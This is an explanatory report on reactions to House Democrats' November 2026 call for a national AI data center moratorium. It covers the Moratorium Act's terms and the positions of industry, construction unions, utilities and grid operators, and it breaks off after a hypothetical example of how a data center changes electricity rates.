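# Reactions to the House Democrats' November 2026 call for a national data center moratorium

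## What did the House Democrats ask for in November 2026?

On 17 November 2026, two weeks after Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, a group of House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. It would ban building or expanding AI data centers until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI. Speaking outside the U.S. Capitol, the group backed the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (the Moratorium Act), which Sen. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had introduced earlier that year. The idea of a halt had been around in Washington for nearly a year, and many of the people likely to react had already stated a view on it.

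### Why data centers became a political issue

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software. Ordinary data centers have held email, bank records and websites for decades. AI data centers train AI models and run them for users, which takes much more computing. Their chips are packed into tall cabinets called racks and give off so much heat that operators often cool them with liquid. One threshold in the Moratorium Act is 20 kilowatts per rack. An American home draws a little over 1 kilowatt on average, so a rack drawing 20 kilowatts uses about as much electricity as 16 homes.

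Much of the anger concerns electricity bills. A utility that connects a very large customer may need new power lines, substations and generating plants, and it usually recovers those costs through the rates it charges across its territory. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a policy paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports a halt, says that a data center in one town can raise bills for every customer in the service region. Whether bills rise, and by how much, depends on how regulators divide the costs. Some utilities have special terms for very large customers, called large-load tariffs, which are meant to make those customers pay the costs they cause.

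Data centers' electricity consumption is certainly growing. It doubled between 2017 and 2023 and could pass 15% of all U.S. demand by 2030, according to *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026), from the office of Rep. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The 2030 figure is a forecast, and such forecasts depend heavily on how many announced projects companies build.

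People who live near data centers also have complaints. In a statement published by the House Energy and Commerce Democrats, Pallone cited air pollution from diesel generators, chronic noise and light, and reports that officials had approved data centers without analyzing their water use, even in places short of water. He also objected to a federal effort to speed up approval of chemicals for use in data centers, including new PFAS, industrial chemicals that persist for a very long time in the environment. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that residents have also accused local leaders of making secret deals with developers, and want companies to keep their promises about jobs.

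Towns and states can refuse permits on their own, so none of this obviously calls for a national halt. The AI Now Institute responds that developers simply move. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis, Tennessee, and went across the state line, where it affected the same people because both sides share air and water. The example works well for air pollution near a border but less well for a remote site with no neighbors. Even then, the site's costs may still spread through electricity rates.

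### The press conference

Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, hosted the event on 17 November. In December 2025 it had organized a letter to Congress in which more than 230 organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, demanded a nationwide moratorium on approving and building new data centers (Food & Water Watch's *230+ Groups Call for National Moratorium on New Data Centers*, 2025). Once the Moratorium Act existed, the group gathered support for that instead. Its online petition, Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, is a form letter urging members of Congress to back the bill. According to the form letter, data centers' energy demand will triple by 2028 without regulation, and AI in the United States could use more water than 18.5 million households. The letter gives no source for either number, so they are best read as campaign figures.

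Shauneen Miranda reports in the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) that Rep. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, told the crowd that Americans "from across the political spectrum" should demand a nationwide moratorium. He wanted "an immediate change to the status quo." He blamed the Trump administration, which has pushed for more data centers, and described the president and the White House as "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI." In *Congressmen Call For Moratorium On Data Centers* (2026), from the Massachusetts radio station WHYN, McGovern accuses "big tech oligarchs" of poisoning the water, driving up energy costs and displacing jobs.

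Rep. Chellie Pingree of Maine argued that energy prices are already very high in places like her state and that data centers push costs up further. She said they also strain the grid, pollute the air and water, and harm people's health. Pingree is in line to chair the House subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, joined the call for a halt to new AI data centers, as did advocates.

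Only some House Democrats called for a moratorium. McGovern and Pingree were speaking for themselves and their allies, and the House Democratic caucus had not adopted a moratorium as its position. Before the election, NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming* reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House and its likely next speaker, had not said whether he would push for one, although progressives and grassroots activists were pressing him to. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee was preparing in July to vote on data center energy legislation, and that a moratorium was not under consideration.

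### What the Moratorium Act would do

The bill behind the speakers' request goes well beyond a pause on construction. The full text of the Senate version is public as the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The House text that Ocasio-Cortez released has the same operative sections.

Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. The first is that it is used "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". The bill doesn't define "at scale" or set a minimum size for this test. The second is that it has a power capacity above 20 megawatts (very roughly the average draw of 16,000 homes) and equipment suited to AI computing, meaning either racks that can each receive 20 kilowatts or more, or liquid cooling that reaches individual components. The second test depends on what a building can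 do, so a developer could not avoid it by promising to run no AI there. Connected or adjacent sites under common control count as one, which would stop a company from dividing a large campus into small buildings to stay under the 20-megawatt threshold. A large, old-fashioned data center with air cooling and low-power racks would fall outside the bill unless somebody ran AI models in it at scale.

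From the day the bill becomes law, construction or upgrading of any qualifying site "may not commence or proceed." The word "proceed" means the ban would stop work on half-built projects as well as new ones. Existing data centers could keep running, but their owners could not upgrade them. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, so it is unclear whether swapping old chips for new ones would count. Local officials could apparently go on approving projects, since the bill doesn't ban permits. The groups that wrote to Congress in 2025 had wanted to stop both permits and construction. The bill has no exemption for the military, hospitals or research, and no schedule of fines. The secretary of energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance.

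The halt has no end date. It would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics. This includes policies to prevent AI from displacing jobs, and some way of sharing the companies' wealth with the public.
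- Any data center that a company builds or upgrades afterwards does not raise consumers' utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. Affected communities can approve or reject it, it gets no government subsidy, and it creates union jobs.

Passing those laws would not be enough, because one of them would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. If Congress passed a strict AI safety law next year that did not address jobs or did not explicitly end the moratorium, construction would remain illegal.

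The moratorium would be temporary in the sense that the bill sets out how it would end, but the conditions for ending it are broad and some would be hard to meet. They cover product safety, labor, the distribution of wealth and electricity rates, and some are close to absolute, such as the requirement for a law that *ensures* no data center raises anybody's bill. The AI Now Institute, by contrast, argues for a "time-bound" moratorium that would give states, local governments and utility commissions time to write their own rules. Because the Moratorium Act would be an ordinary law, a later Congress could repeal the halt without meeting any of the conditions. Their force is political, as a statement of what the sponsors would want in exchange for letting construction resume.

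The bill's stated reasons also differ from the ones voters heard at the Capitol. The findings at the front of the bill are mostly about AI itself. They quote technology executives and scientists on mass unemployment, surveillance and human extinction, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes humanity out. Of the ten warnings in the first part, only the last concerns a data center's physical demands. It is about Mark Zuckerberg's project in Louisiana, which is to use three times as much electricity as the city of New Orleans. McGovern and Pingree talked mainly about water, bills and air. A reply that deals fully with electricity costs, such as a company's promise to pay for its own power, would therefore leave most of the bill's demands unaddressed. Ocasio-Cortez had combined the two sets of reasons when she introduced the House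 version. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her office, she blamed the absence of federal AI law for government surveillance with AI, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electric bills.

The bill has two other parts that press reports of the call tended to skip. One would require the Energy Department to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center, covering its financing, water and energy use, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals, wages and number of jobs. Some disputes over data centers persist because nobody outside the companies has these figures, so the reports might be useful even to opponents of a moratorium.

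The other part is an export ban. The secretary of commerce would have to block shipments of computer chips and equipment for AI data centers, or for training and running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to the ones that would end the moratorium. The United States does not have those laws, and probably no other country has anything so broad, so the ban would at first cover nearly the whole world. The sponsors likely included it because a purely domestic halt would encourage companies to ship the same chips abroad and build there. The bill's findings also quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down if others did too. The ban would not cover hardware that other countries make without American parts.

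According to Congress's record of the House bill, the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, each for the provisions within its jurisdiction. The bill most likely went to Foreign Affairs because of its export controls, which that committee handles in the House. Nothing else in the bill falls within the committee's field.

### Dates and sponsors

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. He and Ocasio-Cortez presented it together. The Associated Press immediately judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). As of late August, Sanders was still its only sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026).

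The House bill, H.R. 9442, followed three months later, on 24 June. Ocasio-Cortez had nine cosponsors that day: McGovern, Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, Adelita Grijalva of Arizona, Terri Sewell of Alabama, Jesús García of Illinois, Daniel Goldman of New York, Steve Cohen of Tennessee and André Carson of Indiana. By late August, LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) listed five more: LaMonica McIver of New Jersey, Maxine Waters and Mark DeSaulnier of California, Shomari Figures of Alabama and Kweisi Mfume of Maryland. That made 15 sponsors, all Democrats, or about one House Democrat in fourteen. The group is more mixed than the "progressive" label would suggest, with two members from Alabama and one (Cohen) whose district includes Memphis.

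Pingree was not on the August list. She may have signed in the three months before the press conference, but her speech is not evidence that she did, since members often support a bill in public without cosponsoring it. Hamawy and Lawrence could not have signed because they do not take office until January 2027. The current Congress ends then and its unpassed bills lapse, so the bill would have to be reintroduced before either could vote for it.

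### The election and public opinion

The midterms largely explain the timing. Democrats had won the Senate and what Miranda called a landslide majority in the House, after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue. People choose members of Congress for many reasons, though, so the result was not necessarily a vote on data centers.

In *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, Merino (2026) counted 41 ballot measures in eight states that proposed bans or restrictions on data centers. State legislatures had been more hesitant. Fourteen had considered moratoriums by the time Broadband Breakfast published *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers*, and seven of those proposals had already failed.

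Broadband Breakfast also cited a survey in which 75% of U.S. adults lacked confidence that developers would cover the cost of the infrastructure their data centers need. Seven large companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had by then signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise to cover those costs. The 75% figure doesn't measure support for the Moratorium Act, because a person can doubt the companies and still prefer a binding rule on costs to a halt in construction.

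In the week before the press conference, Republican Sen. Josh Hawley of Missouri also urged his party to act on data centers before it lost its Senate majority, and his plans included a moratorium, according to Newsweek.

### Which statements count as answers

Hawley made his appeal days before the Democrats' event, but it could easily be mistaken for a reply because it concerned the same idea. So many people had already taken public positions that it is necessary to check the dates and wording of their statements to tell who was answering whom.

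A *direct answer* is a statement made in reply to the House Democrats' call of 17 November, whether or not it names McGovern or the bill. Few such statements are known. A *later general statement* is one made after 17 November about data center moratoriums in general, with no sign that the call prompted it. A *standing position* is a view that a person or organization stated before the call, such as Pallone's support in June or Hawley's in November.

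The positions that companies and politicians already held are good evidence of what they think about a moratorium but poor evidence of how they reacted to the November call, since the election could have changed their minds or at least their tactics. Silence is even harder to interpret. A trade group that had opposed a halt since spring had little reason to repeat itself for one press conference, and a lobbyist who thought the bill had no chance might not have wanted to draw more attention to it.

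## How did the AI and data center industry answer?

There is no known direct response to the November call from the Data Center Coalition, the trade association for data center companies, or from the building trades unions, whose members build the sites. It is unclear whether individual companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia responded. It is also unclear whether there was a response from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable or the political groups that AI companies fund. The industry's opposition to moratoriums is fairly clear, though, because companies and unions had campaigned against them for much of 2026. Almost all of their statements are general positions they took before 17 November.

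John Ashford, who runs the public relations firm Hawthorn Group, said after the election that the industry faced a "fundamentally new political reality". *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reported his comment on 12 November, five days before the call, so it can't be a reply. Voters had just backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one of 41 ballot measures on data centers. Ashford thought companies would have to work with communities and explain themselves to the new lawmakers. He was not speaking for a trade group, and his quoted remarks don't mention a national halt.

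Johnson (2026) reports in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* that the building trades were backing BAAJA, the Senate-passed bill to speed up construction permits, in the weeks after the call. Their support is consistent with opposing a moratorium, but it isn't a response to McGovern.

### The industry's position before the call

The industry's response was also hard to find when Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez launched the Moratorium Act in March. The Associated Press report *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction* (Daly, 2026) quoted politicians from both parties but no company or trade group. It did list the companies that had signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge earlier that month, including OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and the four largest hyperscalers.

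The Data Center Coalition welcomed the pledge and argued that data centers "are not optional infrastructure", since hospitals, banks, schools and air traffic controllers depend on them. The Moratorium Act would leave existing data centers running, so the argument applies better to new ones. For example, the halt could block a new cloud site that would mostly serve banks and hospitals.

In another statement on 23 July, the Data Center Coalition (2026) thanked President Trump for his support and promised that companies would pay their full energy costs and invest in local jobs. The statement came nine days after New York paused permits for large data centers, but it was about the administration's policy, not a moratorium.

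Early in the year, the companies were also buying advertisements that presented data centers as job creators, according to E&E News' *Data centers have a political problem*. A new AI trade group gave members of Congress talking points and organized visits to data centers, and the Data Center Coalition nearly tripled its lobbying spending.

OpenAI went further in September, when it joined and helped fund a new coalition called the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance's other backers include the private equity firm Blackstone, the Blackstone-owned data center operator QTS, the Japanese investor SoftBank and several construction unions. Nichols (2026) reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the alliance offers to help state and local officials write standards for data centers in 2027, and hopes in return to prevent moratoriums. It planned its first campaigns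 in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina. Of the industry's existing positions, the alliance's is probably the closest to a considered response to the idea of a halt.

The alliance's poll in Ohio found that 67% of respondents had an unfavorable opinion of data centers and 18% a favorable one. Opinion reversed when the pollsters described data centers that pledged to keep electricity costs low, create jobs and generate tax revenue. The companies liked this result, but respondents more or less had to assume that the pledges would be kept, and most adults lack confidence that developers will cover their costs.

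The alliance's focus on states may also help explain why the industry said so little in reply to a press conference in Washington. States and towns grant most of the permits a data center needs, and by September a state had already stopped granting some of them.

### New York's one-year pause

On 14 July 2026 Gov. Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, made New York the first state to impose a data center moratorium. Her executive order pauses environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Agencies are to use that time to develop a regulatory framework, including a general environmental review that would give companies consistent standards. The order also directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to identify possible new rules and policies, according to Brookings'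 *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

The order is much milder than the Moratorium Act. Its size threshold is two and a half times as high, and it has a time limit. It withholds permits but doesn't halt construction, so a developer that already held its state permits in July could presumably keep building. The Moratorium Act would require the same developer to stop.

New York's order pausing permits still alarmed the industry. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) that the real worry was "the precedent", because if a state that large could pause permits, developers had to assume it could happen anywhere. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, a trade group, warned that things would "get a lot worse" unless the industry woke up and started solving the problem, in effect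 conceding that the industry had a problem of its own. Sanders also treated the order as a precedent, and said that an idea people had recently dismissed as radical was entering the mainstream.

New York's builders were angrier. *New York contractors decry state’s data center moratorium, the nation’s first* (Thibault, 2026) quotes one building expert as saying the order "sends a hell of a message". The New York Building Congress, which represents the construction industry in and around New York City, predicted in its *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) that the moratorium would damage the state's economy and eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. The group agreed that communities need protection from rising utility rates and that environmental reviews and labor protections matter, but objected that a moratorium provides none of these.

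That complaint is a little unfair to Hochul's order, which pauses permits so that agencies can write such protections. It is a stronger objection to the Moratorium Act, because Congress would have no deadline, while New York's agencies have up to a year to write their rules.

Developers' response to the state restrictions is easier to see nationally than in New York. Hyperscalers were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in October despite restrictions in some states, according to *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026), so the state measures had not stopped the national boom. This doesn't settle whether New York's pause drove projects away, because national construction would look much the same if a few had moved to other states or waited.

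Some New York lawmakers think the pause is too weak. In June the legislature passed a broader bill, A11560, which would have required very large data centers to run on 90% renewable power by 2040. The governor's order doesn't include that requirement, as Public Citizen noted in *New York Governor Hochul’s Data Center Moratorium Omits Stronger Climate Provisions*. The Alliance for Green Economy, an environmental group, welcomed the order in *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits* as protection for "some communities" and asked Hochul to sign the bill too, because it would protect more of them. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Assemblymember Anna Kelles called the order "a step in the right direction" but stressed how it differed from the bill.

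The dispute continued after the November call. On 2 December, State Sen. Kristen Gonzalez spoke at a rally as the stricter legislation made its way to the governor, according to Dalban (2026) in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. Part of the disagreement is about what should follow a pause. The order gives agencies time to write rules, but its critics want some of those rules in law now.

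### Jobs, tax revenue and investment

Proponents say data centers create jobs, widen the tax base and bring in investment, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government. The best-supported of these claims is that data centers create construction jobs.

In some places the building trades now depend on data center work. A union official in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that members of the area's building trades council spend at least 40% of their hours on data centers, according to Fortune (2026). For the electricians' local in metropolitan Washington, D.C., the figure is at least 50%. These are the unions' own estimates, but union leaders know how many hours their members work. The unions have also been expanding their training centers to keep up with demand.

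Data centers' share of construction nationally is less clear, because two published figures differ widely. *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that data centers made up 2.3% of all U.S. construction spending, or $50 billion, in April 2026. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) puts the share at nearly 30% of the value of all construction, after growth of more than 34% in a year. The lower figure is almost certainly right for construction as a whole, because if $50 billion is 2.3%, the total is about $2.2 trillion, roughly what the country spends on construction in a year. The $50 billion must therefore be an annual rate. The 30% probably describes a narrower category of building.

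A national halt would hit a small part of the construction industry very hard, especially electricians. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) says in *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) that 45 to 70 percent of a typical data center's construction costs go to electrical subcontractors. Some of the displaced workers could find jobs on factories, hospitals or power lines, but a union local that gets half its hours from data centers could not easily replace those hours.

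The industry's jobs argument is weakest on permanent jobs. A proposed data center in Genesee County, New York, would cost $19.4 billion. IBEW's *Support the Genesee County Stream Data Centers Project by Friday, April 17th*, an appeal to union members, says the project would create more than 1,200 construction jobs a year for five years and 125 permanent jobs. That is about one permanent job for every $155 million. Construction would provide about 6,000 worker-years of employment, which the permanent staff would take 48 years to match. The union supports the project, so its figures are unlikely to understate the jobs.

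One project can't represent the whole industry, but the proportions are plausible for a building that mostly houses machines. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* similarly concluded that data centers create local jobs, but fewer than their advocates claim.

IBEW Local 43, which represents electricians in central New York, argues in an undated letter, *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, that critics who count only on-site jobs overlook the substations, transmission lines and energy storage that data centers require. The union says these create years of construction work and long-term jobs at utilities. That seems right, but most of this work is still construction, and somebody has to pay for the new equipment.

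Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, had a better answer. When lawmakers dismissed a project because its jobs were temporary, he told Plautz that the construction industry "is about a string of temporary jobs". An electrician doesn't need any one site to last 30 years, so long as there is another site afterwards. If he is right, the length of a moratorium matters a great deal. Other projects might fill the gap left by a one-year pause on permits, but if the halt had no end date, workers wouldn't know when the next data center job was coming.

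The tax argument is harder to judge because a data center's contribution depends on how much tax officials have agreed to waive. Many states offer tax incentives for data centers. Servers and chips make up much of the cost of an AI data center, and owners replace them every few years, so a state that exempts them from sales tax gives up a large, recurring source of revenue. The host county may still collect substantial property tax, unless it has waived that too, so a project can be a good deal for the county but a poor one for the state.

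The industry's supporters warn that a halt would cost communities tax revenue, but some of them are also fighting to keep data center tax breaks. Virginia's building trades council has resisted efforts to roll back that state's incentives, and in Illinois the operating engineers' union has opposed Gov. JB Pritzker's proposed two-year pause in tax incentives. Local 43 wants New York to keep public incentives but tie them to wages, training and measurable community benefits, while the Moratorium Act's sponsors want no subsidies.

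### The construction unions

Congressional Democrats may find the unions harder to dismiss than the companies. In a May memo, the IBEW asked its roughly 900,000 members to urge Congress to oppose any bill that bans data center construction. According to Bloomberg Law, the memo said such bans would "eliminate critical opportunities for union workers". The union also wants strong labor standards and for data center owners to pay their fair share of electricity costs. Its legislative director said its list of principles had drawn more responses from Capitol Hill than anything the union had sent there before.

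After Pallone called for a national halt, another union, the United Association (UA), which represents plumbers and pipefitters, complained that he had "blindsided allies and opponents alike". UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026), posted on 2 July, called on members to fight back at the local, state and federal levels. The union's president, Mark McManus, also responded with a letter. The union took this position before the November call, but it is a good guide to how the union would have answered McGovern.

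The unions also have contracts with the industry. In April, North America's Building Trades Unions, an umbrella group for more than 3 million workers, announced an agreement covering OpenAI's Stargate project in Michigan and a training partnership with Microsoft (NABTU, 2026). The Michigan deal is a project labor agreement, which sets wages and working conditions for a site in advance. The companies get skilled workers, and Mike Monroe, the umbrella group's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that it also helps companies to have the unions "in the room" when they deal with a community.

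Other unions see AI mainly as a threat to their members' jobs. National Nurses United has endorsed the Moratorium Act. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, favors a slowdown, but her union had not endorsed the bill by June. The American Federation of Teachers wanted safeguards without a moratorium and deferred to the AFL-CIO, the federation that most large unions belong to.

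The AFL-CIO has not backed the halt. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that several leaders at the federation's June convention made clear they did not support the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposal. The convention passed a resolution that called for union labor on data centers, for companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for protections against AI in the workplace. These demands are close to some of the conditions that the Moratorium Act would require Congress to meet before construction resumes, but the federation wants them met while construction continues.

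Industry groups and unions usually say they prefer targeted rules to a blanket ban. In the states, they have supported some such rules and opposed others. Plautz reported that union opposition had helped defeat bills to regulate data centers in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Colorado, Democrats dropped a bill with clean energy requirements after labor groups opposed it, even though its sponsor had added tax breaks to win them over. But unions helped write the standards that Pennsylvania's governor proposed in May, and an IBEW local in California supported a bill that offered faster permits to data centers that met environmental and labor standards.

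Maine is perhaps the clearest example of how much restriction the unions will accept. They supported a bill there to study possible restrictions, but withdrew their support when lawmakers added a temporary ban. The governor vetoed the bill.

### Would the projects move elsewhere?

The most common industry objection to New York's pause was that the projects would go to other states. The New York Building Congress said the work, and often the workers, would go with them. Local 43 argued that people would still want the services data centers provide, so a ban in New York would push construction into states with weaker environmental standards and more fossil fuel power. A labor coalition in Colorado made the same prediction about Wyoming.

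This is plausible, because a company that needs computing power soon will look at other sites if one state makes it wait a year. But a prediction that projects will leave isn't evidence that they did. The main documented case is still the Memphis project that the AI Now Institute cites, and the institute's source concerns a $20 billion data center that Elon Musk's company xAI planned in Mississippi. One move of a few miles shows that displacement can happen, but not how often it does or how far projects will go.

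Displacement may have limits, because a developer needs land, a power connection and a willing local government, and willing governments were becoming scarcer. Nichols reported that Texas, where Gov. Greg Abbott had enthusiastically promoted data centers, halted approvals in early August, about three weeks after New York's order. Hoefer similarly said that developers had to assume a pause could happen anywhere.

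Supporters of a national moratorium accept the displacement argument and use it to support their own case. The AI Now Institute calls this a collective action problem, since a place that refuses a data center may send it to a neighbor. If so, a state pause is weak and a national one would work better, because developers could not move their projects to another state. Industry evidence that projects left New York would therefore strengthen the case for a national moratorium.

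A national halt would still leave other countries, which is where the argument about China and the bill's export ban come in.

A national halt would be worse for the construction unions than a state one. If New York stops building data centers, an electrician from Syracuse can travel to a job in Ohio or Pennsylvania. Under the Moratorium Act, those jobs would stop too. The IBEW counted more than 1,600 data centers under construction in May, and crews at any that qualified as AI data centers would have to stop work.

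## How did electric utilities and grid operators answer?

The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association for investor-owned electric companies, and the utilities Dominion and American Electric Power (AEP) are not known to have answered the November call directly. It is unclear whether any response came from Southern, Exelon, NextEra, the national associations of publicly owned utilities and electric cooperatives, or PJM, the company that operates the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Utilities did say a good deal about the election that month, mostly to their investors.

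Before the election, utility executives often promoted their lists of prospective data centers. Afterwards they stressed that other customers were also driving growth, that they shared the public's concern about energy costs, and that they had good relationships with incoming officials, according to Lutz (2026), in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*. The article appeared eight days after the press conference, with a photograph of Will Lawrence, a member-elect who had joined the call for a moratorium, among people holding signs against data centers. But utilities mostly hold their third-quarter earnings calls in late October and early November, so most of these executives had probably spoken before the press conference on 17 November and were responding to the election rather than to the call for a moratorium.

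Duke Energy changed less than most. Penrod (2026), in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan*, reported on 6 November that Duke's executives said the election would not alter their focus on growth. The company's pipeline of large customers stood at 15.4 gigawatts, almost the same as in the first quarter, and Duke planned to spend $103 billion, with a heavy focus on new gas plants. One gigawatt is 50 times the Moratorium Act's 20-megawatt threshold.

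James Burke, who runs the power producer Vistra, told investors on 6 November that the midterm results in Texas and elsewhere had made the outlook for data centers clearer. He also said that speculation by developers had inflated the queues of projects waiting to connect, especially in Texas (Howland 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

EEI's standing position is that data centers should connect to the grid and pay their way. In January, EEI (2026) supported a proposal from President Trump and a group of governors to make technology companies fund new power plants in PJM's region. In July, when the White House expanded its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, EEI's chief executive, Drew Maloney, said that connecting data centers responsibly "creates win-wins in our communities" (White House, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, 2026). Maloney was talking about how to connect data centers,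 but someone with that view seems unlikely to welcome a halt.

### Who gains from new demand

State regulators set an investor-owned utility's rates so that they cover its operating costs and also pay a return on the money its shareholders have put into power lines, substations and plants. The utility normally passes on the cost of fuel without a profit, so the main way to earn more is to build more. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on new lines, shareholders supply half the money, and regulators allow them a 10% return. The project adds about $50 million to the first year's profit, then a little less each year as the equipment loses value. (These figures are invented, but the method is standard.)

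Data centers give utilities a reason to build on a scale not seen in a long time. A few days before the election, Howland (2026) reported in *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* that AEP's contracts with large customers had jumped 22% to 84 GW, mainly because of a single 10.4-GW data center in Ohio. AEP (2026) raised its growth outlook at the same time. A national halt would put much of AEP's investment plan in doubt.

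The same incentive makes utilities awkward judges of which projects are real, because turning away a doubtful project may also mean losing a reason to invest. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists the utility profit model among the complications for state regulators and others trying to weed out speculative data centers.

Publicly owned utilities and cooperatives have no outside shareholders, so if a new data center brings in more money than it costs to serve, the surplus can lower everybody's rates, and if it brings in less, the other customers cover the loss. That risk hasn't made all of them wary. A week after the November call, the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority was promoting a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new large-load tariff, according to Utility Dive's *West Virginia greenlights $2.5B gas plant* (2026).

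PJM owns no power plants or lines and earns no return on building them. It balances supply and demand, which is getting harder. In its winter outlook, PJM (2026) expected to have about 182 GW of capacity for a record winter peak of about 147.5 GW, plus 3.2 GW of exports. That leaves roughly 32 GW to cover breakdowns and extreme cold. Data centers could add as much as 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030, according to PJM's *Planning*, although some of that growth has already happened. A construction halt would therefore make PJM's job easier, at least for a few years. PJM has instead looked for ways to connect data centers without running short of power. Three months of talks in 2025 produced 12 proposals, but none won a supermajority of PJM's members, and its board then wrote its own plan.

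Utilities don't want to take on every risk that comes with data centers. PJM planned to buy emergency generating capacity as a backstop, but Brian Tierney, chief executive of the utility FirstEnergy, objected that this would shift risk onto utilities. He wanted power plant developers to sign contracts directly with data centers, according to Energy Central's *the spending spike*.

### How much of the demand is real?

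In August, Texas's grid operator delayed a review of an estimated 474 GW of requests to connect to the grid, after Gov. Greg Abbott called for an audit of every data center in the queue (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The requests total more than three times the peak demand PJM expected this winter across all its states, and not all of the projects will be built.

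Developers ask for far more power than they will use because applying costs little. They can apply in several places, see which utility offers the earliest connection, and drop the other applications. A former Texas utility commissioner told Columbus Free Press that when holding a place in the queue in case you need it is worth more than it costs, "you'll buy queue positions all day long."

PJM has no such queue and relies on utilities to report what is coming. Twelve of them presented their requests on 29 September, and PJM (2026) was reviewing these under new guidelines meant to account for how likely each project is. Utilities had already begun to cut their forecasts. After those cuts, PJM's backstop purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, against an initial target of 6,800, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement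 plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026).

This makes the effect of a moratorium hard to estimate. The analytics firm Orennia calculated that 191 GW of planned data centers, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the midterms. Wilden (2026) reported the figure in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* on the day of the press conference. If much of that capacity was never going to be built, a moratorium would stop less construction and save less electricity than the figure implies.

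### How a data center changes other customers' bills

When a large data center applies to connect, the utility works out what it needs to build and pays for it up front. It then asks state regulators to add the cost, plus a return, to the total it may collect from customers each year. The regulators divide that total among households, businesses and large industrial users, and set a rate for each group. The data center also starts paying bills, so the utility has higher costs but sells more electricity to spread them over. The law firm Latham & Watkins explained in *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026) that other customers' bills can rise or fall as a result. The outcome depends largely on whether the utility has spare capacity.

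In a simplified hypothetical example, a small utility has yearly costs of $1.0 billion and charges every customer the same rate. It sells 10 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a year, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then asks for another 2 TWh a year.

| Invented case | Yearly cost | Electricity sold | Price per kWh | Yearly bill for a home using 10,000 kWh |
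|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0bn | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents | $1,000 |
| It adds $0.1bn of cost | $1.1bn | 12 TWh | 9.2 cents | $917 |
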